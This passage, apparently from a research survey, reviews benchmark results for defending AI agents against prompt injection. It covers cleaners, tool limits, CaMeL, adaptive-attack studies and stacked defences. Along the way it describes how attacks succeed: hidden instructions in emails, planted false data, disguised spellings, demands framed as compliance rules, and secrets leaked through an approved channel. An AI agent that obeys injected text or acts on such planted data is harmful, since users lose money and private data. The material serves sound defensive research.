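The utility figures depend partly on whether an agent can recover after a refusal. With the repeated prompt, the provenance policy refused at least one call in 151 of 485 attack-free runs, and the agent still finished 36 of those tasks. FIDES's policy refused calls in 287 runs, of which the agent finished only 10. An agent can try a different recipient after a refusal, but it cannot remove an untrusted document from its context. Runs averaged 10.2 seconds with FIDES's policy, 7.7 with the provenance policy, 6.4 with the filter and 5.9 with the repeated prompt alone.

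This tests FIDES's policy, not the whole system. Palumbo and colleagues applied the policy to AgentDojo's ordinary agent, which directly reads every tool result, including many that FIDES would have hidden. The policy therefore stops the agent from acting once it opens an untrusted document. Adding Costa and colleagues' 8% advantage with GPT-4o would raise the 33.2% to about 41% at most, still well below the provenance policy's result, though the two studies may have set up the policy differently. Palumbo and colleagues also designed the provenance policy themselves, and some of its rules fit particular AgentDojo tools and requests, so agents might complete fewer tasks under it elsewhere.

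### False data

The strongest evidence against relying on the separation of reading from acting comes from attacks that contain no instruction. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, the attacker plants false data, such as an email sender's name, that the model mistakes for information from a trusted source. The agent continues with the user's task but acts on the false data. For example, if the user asks it to follow suggestions only from a project's maintainer, it may accept a stranger's suggestion as the maintainer's.

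The study added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and used GPT-5.2 as the agent's model. It also ran 935 ordinary injections, which succeeded in only 0.2% of cases with no defence and in 0.0% to 0.7% with the various defences. For ordinary injections, this model left separation almost nothing to improve. False data was far more effective:

| Defence | ASR with false data | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
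| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| IsolateGPT, which fixes a plan in advance | 40.7% | – |
| Random tags on the names of data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL without flow tracking | 25.0% | – |
| CaMeL with its normal policies | 23.1% | – |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0.0% | 36.5% |

Without flow tracking, CaMeL is a dual-LLM system that keeps no record of where values came from. It prevented about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but 27 of the 108 attacks still worked. In those cases, false data led the reader to return a wrong value, which the actor's program then used in a call the user wanted. The separation worked as designed, since the actor never read the attacker's text. Dongol found the same limit in the formal model.

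CaMeL's normal policies should have caught many of these values by their origin labels, but they stopped only two more attacks. The study traced this to a bug in CaMeL's software, which dropped the label when the reader extracted a value from a tool result. Without the label, the policy check let the value through. The researchers reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. The 23.1% was measured on the released code, and a corrected version could do considerably better.

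CaMeL's strict mode, which also tracks indirect influences, stopped all 108 attacks. The study presents this as evidence that correct tracking with precise policies can fully prevent false-data attacks. But benign utility fell by 50 points, to a level close to the 29.9% in *SecureClaw*'s re-run. Some of the attacks may therefore have failed because the system refuses so much, rather than because its labels are accurate.

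Progent, which does not separate reading from acting, had about the same attack success rate as CaMeL with its normal policies and reduced benign utility by only 5 points. Its rules stopped a false value whenever they restricted the argument it would have filled, but not otherwise.

The random tags are a simpler measure aimed specifically at this kind of attack. The software adds an unpredictable code to the name of each genuine data field, so an outsider cannot easily imitate one. The tags worked when the agent needed one particular field, such as the sender of a message, but failed when it processed a whole list, because it could still count a false entry towards a total. If the user asks how much they spent last month, an invented transaction changes the answer even though its fields lack the correct code.

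The 49.1% is not an estimate of how often such attacks succeed against deployed assistants. The researchers designed the attacks to exploit this weakness, assumed the attacker knows how the agent's tools format their data, and tested the defences with only one model. An attacker who lacks that knowledge would probably succeed less often. But the attacks were static, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

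## Experiments that clean documents before the agent reads them

Unlike a separate reader, a cleaner gives the agent the document itself, after removing the parts that look like an attack. Four cleaners published in 2025 reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo's stock injection texts to below 6%, and three of them reduced it to nearly zero. The developers of one cleaner regard such scores as evidence that the benchmarks are too easy.

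### Four operations on one email

Suppose a colleague emails the user some notes and asks them to forward a contract to the lawyers. The colleague has also pasted in a passage from a supplier's web page. The passage contains a line in white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant to send the contract to an outside address. Software can clean this email in four ways:

| Operation | What the agent receives | Typical failure |
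|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules strip hidden text and markup | The visible email | A planted line in ordinary black text gets through |
| A classifier blocks any document it flags | Nothing, if the classifier notices the line | The agent loses the notes as well as the attack |
| A model finds suspicious passages and software deletes them | The email without the planted line | The request to forward the contract disappears too |
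| A model rewrites the text | A new version of the email | The new version omits or changes something |

Fixed rules are predictable, and no wording can make a program ignore them, but they act on the form of text rather than its meaning. The experiments below concern the other three operations, which all rely on a model's judgement, and do not test fixed rules on their own.

### Blocking whole documents

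In Shavit's re-scoring, AgentDojo's built-in classifier, from 2024, cut the attack success rate from 45.7% to 7.9%. But benign utility, the share of tasks the agent completes with no attacker present, fell from 67.1% to 42.1%, a loss of 19 of the 76 tasks. The 95% confidence intervals for the two utility figures do not overlap.

In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of a classifier of the same type. It flagged 28.4% of clean tool results and missed 22.0% of those containing an injection. An agent usually reads several results during a task, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If the errors were independent, a task with three clean results would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

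The colleague's email shows why false alarms are hard to avoid. "Please forward the contract to the lawyers" and the planted line are both instructions to send a private document to somebody. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, give a similar example from AgentDojo, an email titled "TODOs for the week" that is mostly harmless instructions. When they trained a filter without showing it the user's request, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo by discarding anything that resembled an instruction, including many instructions that the user needed.

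Two newer classifiers either blocked most ordinary work or let many attacks through. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) tested one that stopped every attack on GPT-4o but cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 67 to 7, out of 97. PromptGuard, a more lenient classifier from Meta, lowered benign utility by only 10 points in Wang and colleagues' tests, but the strongest attack still succeeded 35.7% of the time, compared with 42.5% without the classifier.

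### CommandSans: deleting instructions to an AI

Das and colleagues argue that classifiers do badly because whether an instruction is malicious depends on context. Their cleaner instead looks for words that instruct an AI system and deletes them, malicious or not. For example, it should delete a planted line addressed to an assistant but keep a request for a person to forward a contract.

They built the cleaner as follows:

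1. They took 2,000 examples from a tool-calling dataset and 2,000 from a general collection of instructions and answers. None contained an attack.
2. GPT-4 marked every passage that instructed an AI and left instructions to people unmarked. The researchers checked 100 examples from each labelling run and found errors in fewer than 5%, on average.
3. They trained a small language model to predict, for each token, whether it belonged to a marked passage.
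4. In use, software deletes the tokens that the model marks in each tool result and gives the agent the rest.

The small model can label text but can't follow instructions. Das and colleagues wanted this limit because a capable model used to clean documents is itself open to injection. In one example they give, planted text caused GPT-4, doing the same labelling job, to leave an attack unmarked.

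A second version, CommandSans\*, also trained on more than 5,000 synthetic tool results, many with injections inserted, and on text with random characters and web markup added. On AgentDojo, the two versions had these results:

| Agent's model | Cleaner | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 34.7% | 69.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | CommandSans | 5.8% | 74.2% | 63.0% |
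| GPT-4o | CommandSans\* | 3.5% | 77.3% | 63.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 5.0% | 88.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CommandSans | 1.2% | 84.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | CommandSans\* | 0.7% | 84.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 16.0% | 79.4% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CommandSans | 2.5% | 68.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CommandSans\* | 0.8% | 74.2% | 59.0% |

The results on ordinary tasks without attacks are too noisy to support Das and colleagues' conclusion that the cleaner does not significantly reduce utility. GPT-4o completed eight more of these tasks with CommandSans\* than with no cleaner, and deleting text from clean documents is unlikely to have caused that gain. If chance can add eight tasks, it could also explain much of Gemini's loss of 11 with the first version, or hide a real loss elsewhere.

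AgentDojo was also not a fully independent test. During development, the researchers compared candidate models on tool results from AgentDojo and ASB, and GPT-4's labelling instructions included an example very similar to AgentDojo's stock attack. BIPIA, which plants varied instructions in emails, tables, news articles and code, is a better check on whether the method generalises. CommandSans cut GPT-4o's ASR on it from 57.1% to 13.8%, but CommandSans\* cut it only to 26.5%. The extra training that improved the AgentDojo score apparently made the cleaner worse at recognising other attacks.

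Some evidence suggests that looking for instructions works better than looking for malicious intent. Das and colleagues trained a model similar to CommandSans to delete malicious injections. On AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 21.9% of the time with that model and 5.8% of the time with CommandSans. The two models had different training data, though, which may explain part of the gap.

In AgentDojo's travel workplace, CommandSans raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 11.4% to 22.1%. One attack there only aims to make the agent recommend a particular hotel, so the rate may have risen because the words left after an incomplete deletion look like a favourable review.

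### Human attackers against CommandSans

Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack an email assistant protected by the first version of CommandSans. The assistant could read, search and send email. The attackers had its source code, but not the cleaner's trained weights, and could place one email in the inbox. The assistant then received a fixed request to summarise the emails about the bank UBS. An attack succeeded if the assistant sent the summary to one outside address or a prescribed message to another.

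After each attempt, the attackers could see which words the cleaner had removed and revise their email. This makes it a much harder test of the cleaner than reusing a standard attack text.

| Cleaner | ASR | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 98.0% |
| CommandSans | 2.8% | 99.7% |
| CommandSans\* | 1.7% | 99.4% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 355 emails, of which 122 succeeded without a cleaner, 10 against CommandSans and 6 against CommandSans\*. Most of the successful emails disguised the spelling of important words. One presented its demand as a compliance rule instead of an order, which worked against both versions. Das and colleagues accept this as a limitation of any cleaner that looks for instructions.

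The 2.8% is a share of submissions, not attackers. The attackers could switch the cleaner off while they practised, so some submissions may not have been serious attempts to get past it. The result for CommandSans\* is weaker evidence because Das and colleagues trained that version after the challenge, partly to resist the disguised spellings, and the attackers could not adapt to it.

### PromptArmor: asking a model to find the injection

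PromptArmor, whose developers include several of Progent's, needs no training. It sends each tool result to an ordinary language model, the guard, before the agent sees it:

1. The guard decides whether the text contains a prompt injection.
2. If it does, the guard copies out the injected passage.
3. Software searches the original for the same words in the same order, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes the match.

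The third step is necessary because models often make small errors when copying text. It also limits the damage from a guard's mistakes, since the software can only delete text.

Shi and colleagues tested four guards on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 running the agent. They counted an attack as successful if any of four stock texts worked, which is stricter than averaging the four success rates.

| Guard | Clean results flagged | Injections missed | ASR | Utility under attack |
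|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 72.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 76.4% |

GPT-4.1 almost always found these injections when it acted as a guard, even though it often obeyed them as an agent. Shi and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise an injection even if it is vulnerable to one. This is consistent with Das and colleagues' example of GPT-4 failing as a labeller, because the text in that example was aimed at the cleaner, while the stock texts were written to fool an agent.

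The guard needs to be reasonably capable. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of injections until its instructions included a definition of "prompt injection". Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, wrongly flagged 63% of clean results, while the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family almost never missed an injection or flagged a clean result.

### DataFilter: copying the document without the injection

DataFilter uses a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters to rewrite the document without the injection. The model also receives the user's request, which helps it decide which instructions to keep. For example, if the user asks about this week's tasks, the items in a to-do email are relevant data and should stay.

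Wang and colleagues trained the model on about 19,000 ordinary pairs of an instruction and some data. For each pair, they included one clean copy and three copies with an instruction from another pair inserted at the start, the end or a random point. The correct output was always the data without the insertion.

Early versions had faults that a cleaner that only deletes text cannot have. After removing an injection, the model sometimes invented an ending for the document, so the researchers added examples in which the clean text stopped abruptly. Sometimes it repeated the document endlessly, which they fixed with a new end marker. Rewriting a structured tool result could also break its format, so the software splits such a result into its fields, filters each one and puts them back together.

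Wang and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare several defences for the same GPT-4o agent. The ASR column gives the highest attack success rate among four stock attack texts, while utility under attack was measured with the text that names the user and the model.

| Defence | Highest ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 81.4% | 45.8% |
| PromptGuard | 35.7% | 71.1% | 38.7% |
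| Tool filter | 6.9% | 68.0% | 65.9% |
| PromptArmor | 2.5% | 72.2% | 67.7% |
| DataFilter | 1.2% | 79.4% | 72.4% |

Both cleaners did better than the tool filter on all three measures. This result is the strongest argument for cleaning, because it shows that deleting a familiar attack takes less away from the user than withholding tools. The comparison doesn't show how well cleaners work against unfamiliar attacks, which they can miss. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DataFilter failed against an attack revised to get past it.

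PromptArmor's 9-point loss in benign utility is surprising because its guard rarely flagged clean results in its developers' own tests. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the removal of harmless text. But they had to rebuild PromptArmor without its original code and changed its instructions, so the original may not have the same loss.

The two cleaners differed more on InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants instructions in single tool results. Plainly worded injections succeeded against GPT-4o 34.4% of the time with no defence, 11.2% with PromptArmor and 2.0% with DataFilter. PromptArmor was weaker here probably because these texts lack the conspicuous phrases that make an injection easy to recognise.

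DataFilter adds only an estimated 4% to both the time and the cost of running a GPT-5.1 agent. It works poorly when the user's message is very long, so developers whose software combines the user's request with pages of tool instructions have to extract the request first.

### Two firewalls around the agent's tools

*Indirect Prompt Injections* tests a design that cleans text passing in both directions between the agent and its tools. A *minimiser* checks what the agent sends to a tool and removes private information the task doesn't require. If an injection makes the agent put a security code in an email, the minimiser should delete the code before the email goes out. A *sanitiser* rewrites what the tool returns, leaving out any instruction unrelated to the user's request. Both are language models with short prompts and no special training.

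With GPT-4o, the sanitiser alone had these results on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% → 0.02% | 83.0% → 67.7% | 50.0% → 69.2% |
| ASB | 68.8% → 16.3% | 72.8% → 64.3% | – |
| InjecAgent, plain wording | 8.3% → 0.3% | – | – |
| τ²-bench's predecessor, τ-bench, with data-theft attacks added | 56.1% → 0.0% | 51.7% → 59.1% | 47.4% → 63.9% |

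The attack success rate is close to zero on three of the four benchmarks. On ASB it is 16.3%, but the study attributes most of that to the scoring, because ASB counts any use of certain tools as a successful attack, even when the use is harmless.

The minimiser was less useful. By itself, it lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo only to 18.2%, and benign utility fell to 70.0% because it also deleted information the tools needed. Using both firewalls stopped the last few successful attacks but lowered benign utility to 58.4%.

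The sanitiser reduced benign utility on AgentDojo by 15 percentage points, a large loss for a defence that its developers describe as preserving performance. In the Slack workplace, the loss was 32 points. The study examined nine tasks that the agent failed more often with the sanitiser and attributed the failures to deleted content in only two. In the other seven, the necessary information was still there and the agent made a mistake. But the agent did better on the same tasks with the original text, so rewriting may have made mistakes more likely by changing the wording or layout.

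Rewriting also takes more computation than deleting, because the model must write out every tool result again. On AgentDojo, runs with the sanitiser produced 2.7 times as many output tokens as undefended runs.

### Why near-perfect scores may reflect weak benchmarks

The researchers doubt that two short prompts have solved prompt injection. They argue that such a simple defence can score so well only because the attacks are easy to spot. They also found faults in the benchmarks that distort the other measures.

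AgentDojo has two faults that make utility under attack look too low. Some injections overwrite information the task needs, and some checks reject successful work. In one Slack task, the user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the check requires the colleague's inbox to contain exactly one new message. An agent that sends the right summary fails if it also sends the colleague a second message. Correcting both faults raised an undefended GPT-4o agent's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%.

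The correction changes the case for the sanitiser. On the revised benchmark, it still cut the ASR from 34.3% to almost zero, but utility under attack was about the same with it (72.6%) as without it (72.2%). Benign utility fell substantially, from 82.0% to 67.1%.

ASB's faults are more serious. The benchmark adds the attacker's tools to the agent's even when the agent hasn't chosen them, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the ASR without defences fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. ASB also gives fixed tool replies and checks only which tools the agent called, so an agent can get full marks by calling every legitimate tool in any order, without doing the task properly.

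InjecAgent does not measure utility, so a cleaner that deleted every document would get a perfect score. Its emphatic attacks, which openly tell the model to ignore its instructions, succeeded 3.8% of the time against an undefended GPT-4o, compared with 8.3% for its plain attacks. The researchers suspect that developers have trained newer models to resist such obvious wording.

They recommend no longer using InjecAgent and ASB for security tests, using the corrected AgentDojo, and adding attacks that adapt to the defence. Their criticism applies to tests of all four cleaners, because PromptArmor was tested only on AgentDojo and the other three on at least two of these three benchmarks. The main test it doesn't apply to is the human test of CommandSans.

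### False statements that look like ordinary data

These cleaners look for instructions, so a false statement can pass through. On BIPIA's questions about computer code, CommandSans lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o only from 35.5% to 35.0%. The cleaner correctly removed the planted instructions but left the malicious code that came with them.

A planted instruction can look like genuine content. In one InjecAgent case, the user asks for the latest email about a project, and the tool returns a request to give an emergency vehicle priority at certain junctions, which could be the email's real text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* attributes the sanitiser's few remaining failures on that benchmark to cases like this.

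A stricter output format would not help either. Cheng and Tsao's structured summaries restrict which fields a document can fill, but the document can still fill them with false values.

The attacks in the false-data study and a bill with an altered account number both contain no instructions for a cleaner to find. Giving the cleaner the user's request doesn't help with the bill, because the payment requires an account number, and removing every account number would make the bill impossible to pay.

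## Tests with adaptive attackers, open-ended tasks and stacked defences

DataFilter did well against stock injection texts but failed against an attack revised to get past it. Most of the other results so far also come from tests that used unrevised attacks, short tasks and one defence at a time. When researchers changed these conditions, cleaners lost much of their protection. Tool limits and separation lost less, but agents often stopped completing tasks.

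### Why fixed attacks make a defence look stronger

A fixed attack can fail for reasons that would not stop a real attacker. A classifier may recognise the wording of a public benchmark without recognising injections in general, or the agent's own model may ignore the text. *AgentDyn* suggests that many newer models have probably trained on AgentDojo's strongest attack text. With no defence, that text succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases, so almost any defence would get an excellent score with that model.

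Real attackers choose their text after the defender has chosen a defence, and they can keep revising that text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, gave attackers this advantage against 12 published defences, including some meant to stop users from making a model produce harmful content. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The ASR was above 90% against three of four injection detectors and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Combining detectors did not solve the problem. Attacks also succeeded more than 95% of the time against repeating the user's request after each tool result, a defence that reduced the ASR in every comparison by Palumbo and colleagues. Human attackers succeeded in every scenario they tried.

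Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Their attackers had ample computing power and, in some tests, could see the detector's confidence scores. The results therefore show that determined attackers can break these defences, but not how often ordinary attackers would succeed. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defences limits the agent's tools or separates reading from acting.

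### Ten defences against a cheaper adaptive attack

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences including tool limits and separation against a less powerful attacker. A language model revises the injection over six rounds, with only each version's success rate as feedback. It isn't told which defence the agent has, and its text must work across different user requests.

The main tests cover ten defences and five models in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel workspaces, with 57 user tasks and 389 attack cases. Ma and colleagues left out the office workspace because the agents often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. Leaving it out makes the test harder for tool limits, because the office workspace has the largest share of attacks that a perfect tool list could block.

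Two of the system-level defences are new here:

- **DRIFT** has a model plan the tool calls, with limits on their arguments, before the agent reads any documents. If the agent departs from the plan, a model decides whether the new step fits the user's request. A model also looks for instructions that conflict with the request, so DRIFT is partly a cleaner.
- **ROPE**, which several of the same researchers built, blocks a call if a sensitive argument, such as a payment recipient, comes from untrusted content instead of the user.

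For PIGuard, PromptGuard and ProtectAI's detector, the software deleted only the sentences that the classifier flagged. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the results were:

| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder to ignore instructions in tool results | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
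| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard's perfect score against the fixed attack text was misleading. Under adaptive attack, Progent's attack success rate (ASR) was less than a third of PIGuard's, and the agent's completion rate for ordinary tasks was 19 percentage points higher with Progent. DRIFT's ASR more than doubled but remained low. Ma and colleagues suggest that an attacker can manipulate the models DRIFT consults during a task.

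Some attack success rates fell under adaptive attack because Ma and colleagues required every reported injection to be a new text. A real attacker could reuse the old text, so Progent's attack success rate would then be at least 8.2%.

CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, with an attack success rate of at most 1.8% on any model, but it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models. The exception was GPT-5.4-mini, with which the agent completed 52.6% of ordinary tasks under CaMeL and 47.4% under PIGuard. Progent reduced task completion by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points across the five models.

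A filter helped much less with models that resisted the attack themselves. PIGuard reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's adaptive ASR from 1.8% to 0.8% and its benign utility from 70.2% to 47.4%. However, newer models did not always make the filter unnecessary. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, PIGuard again stopped every fixed attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 8.2% of cases, a higher rate than fixed attacks achieved with no defence.

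A more persistent attacker would probably do better, since increasing the number of rounds from six to 12 raised the ASR against PIGuard from 28.0% to 30.8%. To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks on Progent and DRIFT with a different helper model from the one in the final test, which probably weakened those attacks. When they gave four earlier adaptive attacks the same budget, at least one did better than theirs against DRIFT. The figures come from single runs, so small differences between defences could be due to chance.

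### How much the user leaves to the document

Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's requests by how much of the task depends on outside content, much as *Trident* does:

- **Fully specified:** the request gives the action and all its details, as in changing the user's address to one stated in the message. Questions such as "What's my total spending in March 2022?" also belong here.
- **Parameters left open:** the request names the action, but the agent has to look up some details. Paying the bill in "bill-december-2023.txt" is an example.
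- **Action left open:** the document decides what the agent should do, as when the user asks it to complete everything on an online to-do list.

The table gives the adaptive ASR for each kind with GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Fully specified | Parameters left open | Action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
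| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |

If the user has told the agent to do whatever the document requires, an attacker can present the harmful action as ordinary task data, without the commands that filters look for. This can also work when the user specifies the task and leaves only the details to the document. In one bill-payment run, PIGuard removed the fixed injection but passed the adapted version unchanged because no sentence in it looked like a command. The agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled.

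A request to complete a to-do list doesn't specify which actions are needed, so Progent and DRIFT often permit only tools that read data at first. These limits block an injected payment however the attacker words it, but they also block a payment that the list legitimately requires, unless the system later allows it.

The evidence for open actions is thin, with only 24 attack cases from four user tasks. One of those tasks asks the agent only to read a web page, which could also count as fully specified. AgentDyn has 114 open-action cases, and Progent and DRIFT both did worse on these than on fully specified requests. Progent's adaptive ASR was 15.8% for open actions and 7.9% for fully specified requests, and DRIFT's was 14.0% and 1.8%. Both open-action rates were far below the 81.6% without a defence.

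### Tasks that the agent cannot plan in advance

*AgentDyn*, a benchmark released in February 2026, reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan therefore reduces task completion on AgentDojo only slightly. All 60 of AgentDyn's own tasks, which cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, require replanning. On average, a task takes 7.1 steps and involves three applications, and the agent has about 33 tools available.

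Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first, so an agent can no longer rely on ignoring every outside instruction to complete the task. The placement of the attacks is also more realistic, because the attacker can write only where an outsider plausibly could, such as in a web page's advertising banner rather than its main text.

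With GPT-4o and AgentDojo's strong fixed text, the defences had these results:

| Defence | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 53.3% | 55.5% |
| Tool filter | 4.2% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| Progent | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| DRIFT | 0.8% | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| PIGuard | 1.7% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| PromptGuard | 27.2% | 60.0% | 20.8% |

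With the tool filter, the agent completed only 5 of 60 ordinary tasks, because the filter withheld tools that seemed irrelevant to the original request but became necessary later. Progent can change its rules during a task, but it had trouble choosing permissions from so many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool. Progent's result depends on the model, since it completed 25.0% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

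CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. *AgentDyn* attributes this to CaMeL's fixed program, which can't add steps that become apparent only later. The set-up may also have contributed, because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each workplace. Ma and colleagues gave this need as their reason for not testing CaMeL on AgentDyn.

ProtectAI and PIGuard could not reliably distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. PromptGuard mostly left ordinary documents alone, but when it detected an attack, it discarded the whole tool result, including information needed for the task. Utility therefore fell sharply under attack, and more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

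These results probably overstate the loss for an assistant that can consult its user. Agents often stopped to ask for confirmation, so the researchers told them to finish every task without asking. Some of the researchers helped build DRIFT and PIGuard, although PIGuard's poor score suggests the benchmark isn't simply biased towards their work.

Ma and colleagues later ran their adaptive attack on the same 560 cases, using GPT-4o-mini:

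| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 59.1% | 46.7% |
| ProtectAI | 8.2% | 19.1% | 1.7% |
| PIGuard | 6.6% | 14.8% | 25.0% |
| DataFilter | 21.4% | 36.6% | 41.7% |
| Progent | 15.2% | 12.7% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT | 3.6% | 7.7% | 18.3% |
| ROPE | 2.1% | 2.9% | 43.3% |

A defence that blocks nearly all useful work can still let attacks through. With ProtectAI, the agent completed one in 60 ordinary tasks, but the attacker succeeded in almost a fifth of attacked runs.

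Only ROPE combined a low ASR with little loss of utility. It checks where sensitive values come from without having to predict which tools the task will require, which may explain why it worked better when plans changed. But with Gemini 2.5 Flash, its benign utility was 25.0%, compared with 36.7% without a defence. Independent replication would be especially useful because ROPE's developers ran these tests.

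### What happens when defences interfere with each other

If each defence misses different attacks, using several together should stop more attacks. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in November with 13 defences, singly and in 52 stacks of two to four. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, with 40 runs without attacks and 240 with attacks for each single defence or stack.

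One of their defences, TaskShield, checks whether each proposed tool call serves the user's request. Another, called delimiters, marks where outside text begins and ends. Selected results with fixed attacks were:

| Defences | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 80.0% | 63.8% |
| Tool filter | 4.2% | 52.5% | 52.9% |
| Delimiters and tool filter | 0.4% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
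| TaskShield and CommandSans | 0.0% | 50.0% | 46.3% |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans | 0.0% | 5.0% | 7.1% |

The pair of delimiters and a tool filter used 40% fewer tokens than the undefended agent, but its small loss of utility was probably luck. There is no obvious reason why marking the edges of outside text would restore ten of the tasks that the tool filter lost, and among so many arrangements some will score well by chance. When Chen and colleagues added 40 ordinary runs, the pair's overall benign utility fell to 70.0%, which implies about 62.5% in the new runs alone. With Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the pair's task completion rate was 15 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's.

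The four-defence stack failed 38 of its 40 ordinary runs. Chen and colleagues compared these failures with runs of the individual defences and smaller stacks, and attributed 30 of the 38 to interactions between defences. In one example, spotlighting added a marker to a file's ID, so the file tool could not find the file. In another, the agent had to copy the title "Help me", but CommandSans deleted "Help" because it looked like an instruction.

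Some of the lost utility can be recovered. When the software recorded where each cleaned piece of text came from, the four-defence stack's benign utility rose from 5.0% to 35.0% while its ASR stayed at zero. The original 5.0% was also partly due to Gemini, which often produced badly formatted tool calls with this stack. With the same stack, Qwen-Max completed 47.5% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 50.0%, though both results were at least 30 points lower than with no defence.

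The extra defences did not provide better protection against attacks written for a particular stack. Chen and colleagues ran 100 such attacks against each of three stacks, then repeated the same attacks without a defence:

| Defences | ASR with the stack | ASR without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters and tool filter | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| TaskShield and CommandSans | 11.0% | 44.0% |
| All four | 8.0% | 14.0% |

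Delimiters and the tool filter reduced the ASR by little more than half here, compared with about 97% against fixed attacks. The stacks can be compared only approximately because each faced different attacks. In a further test, an automated attacker with up to five attempts per task found one successful attack against each stack, but the test covered only eight to ten tasks per stack.

### When one defence reopens a route that another closed

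A stack can also fail because one part deliberately makes an exception to another. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, studied a coding agent that sometimes has to send a report to an approved service. Their system, also from November, has three parts:

1. A guard checks each tool call the agent proposes, including whether it may contact the requested destination.
2. A sandbox, which is a restricted environment for running programs, blocks network access and changes to protected files.
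3. A mediator outside the sandbox sends the requests that the guard has approved.

The guard checks where a request is going but not what it contains. If an injection makes the agent add a secret to its report, the mediator sends the secret to the approved service along with the report.

Singh and Srinivasa ran a pilot, then a larger set of tasks. They counted an attack as harmful if it leaked a secret, contacted an unauthorised service or changed a protected file.

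| Defences | Harm, pilot | Ordinary tasks completed, pilot | Harm, larger set | Ordinary tasks completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7/14 | 8/8 | 12/36 | 24/24 |
| Guard | 2/14 | 8/8 | 6/36 | 24/24 |
| Sandbox | 0/14 | 6/8 | 0/36 | 12/24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2/14 | 8/8 | 4/36 | 24/24 |
| The same, with a search for secrets | 0/14 | 8/8 | 2/36 | 24/24 |

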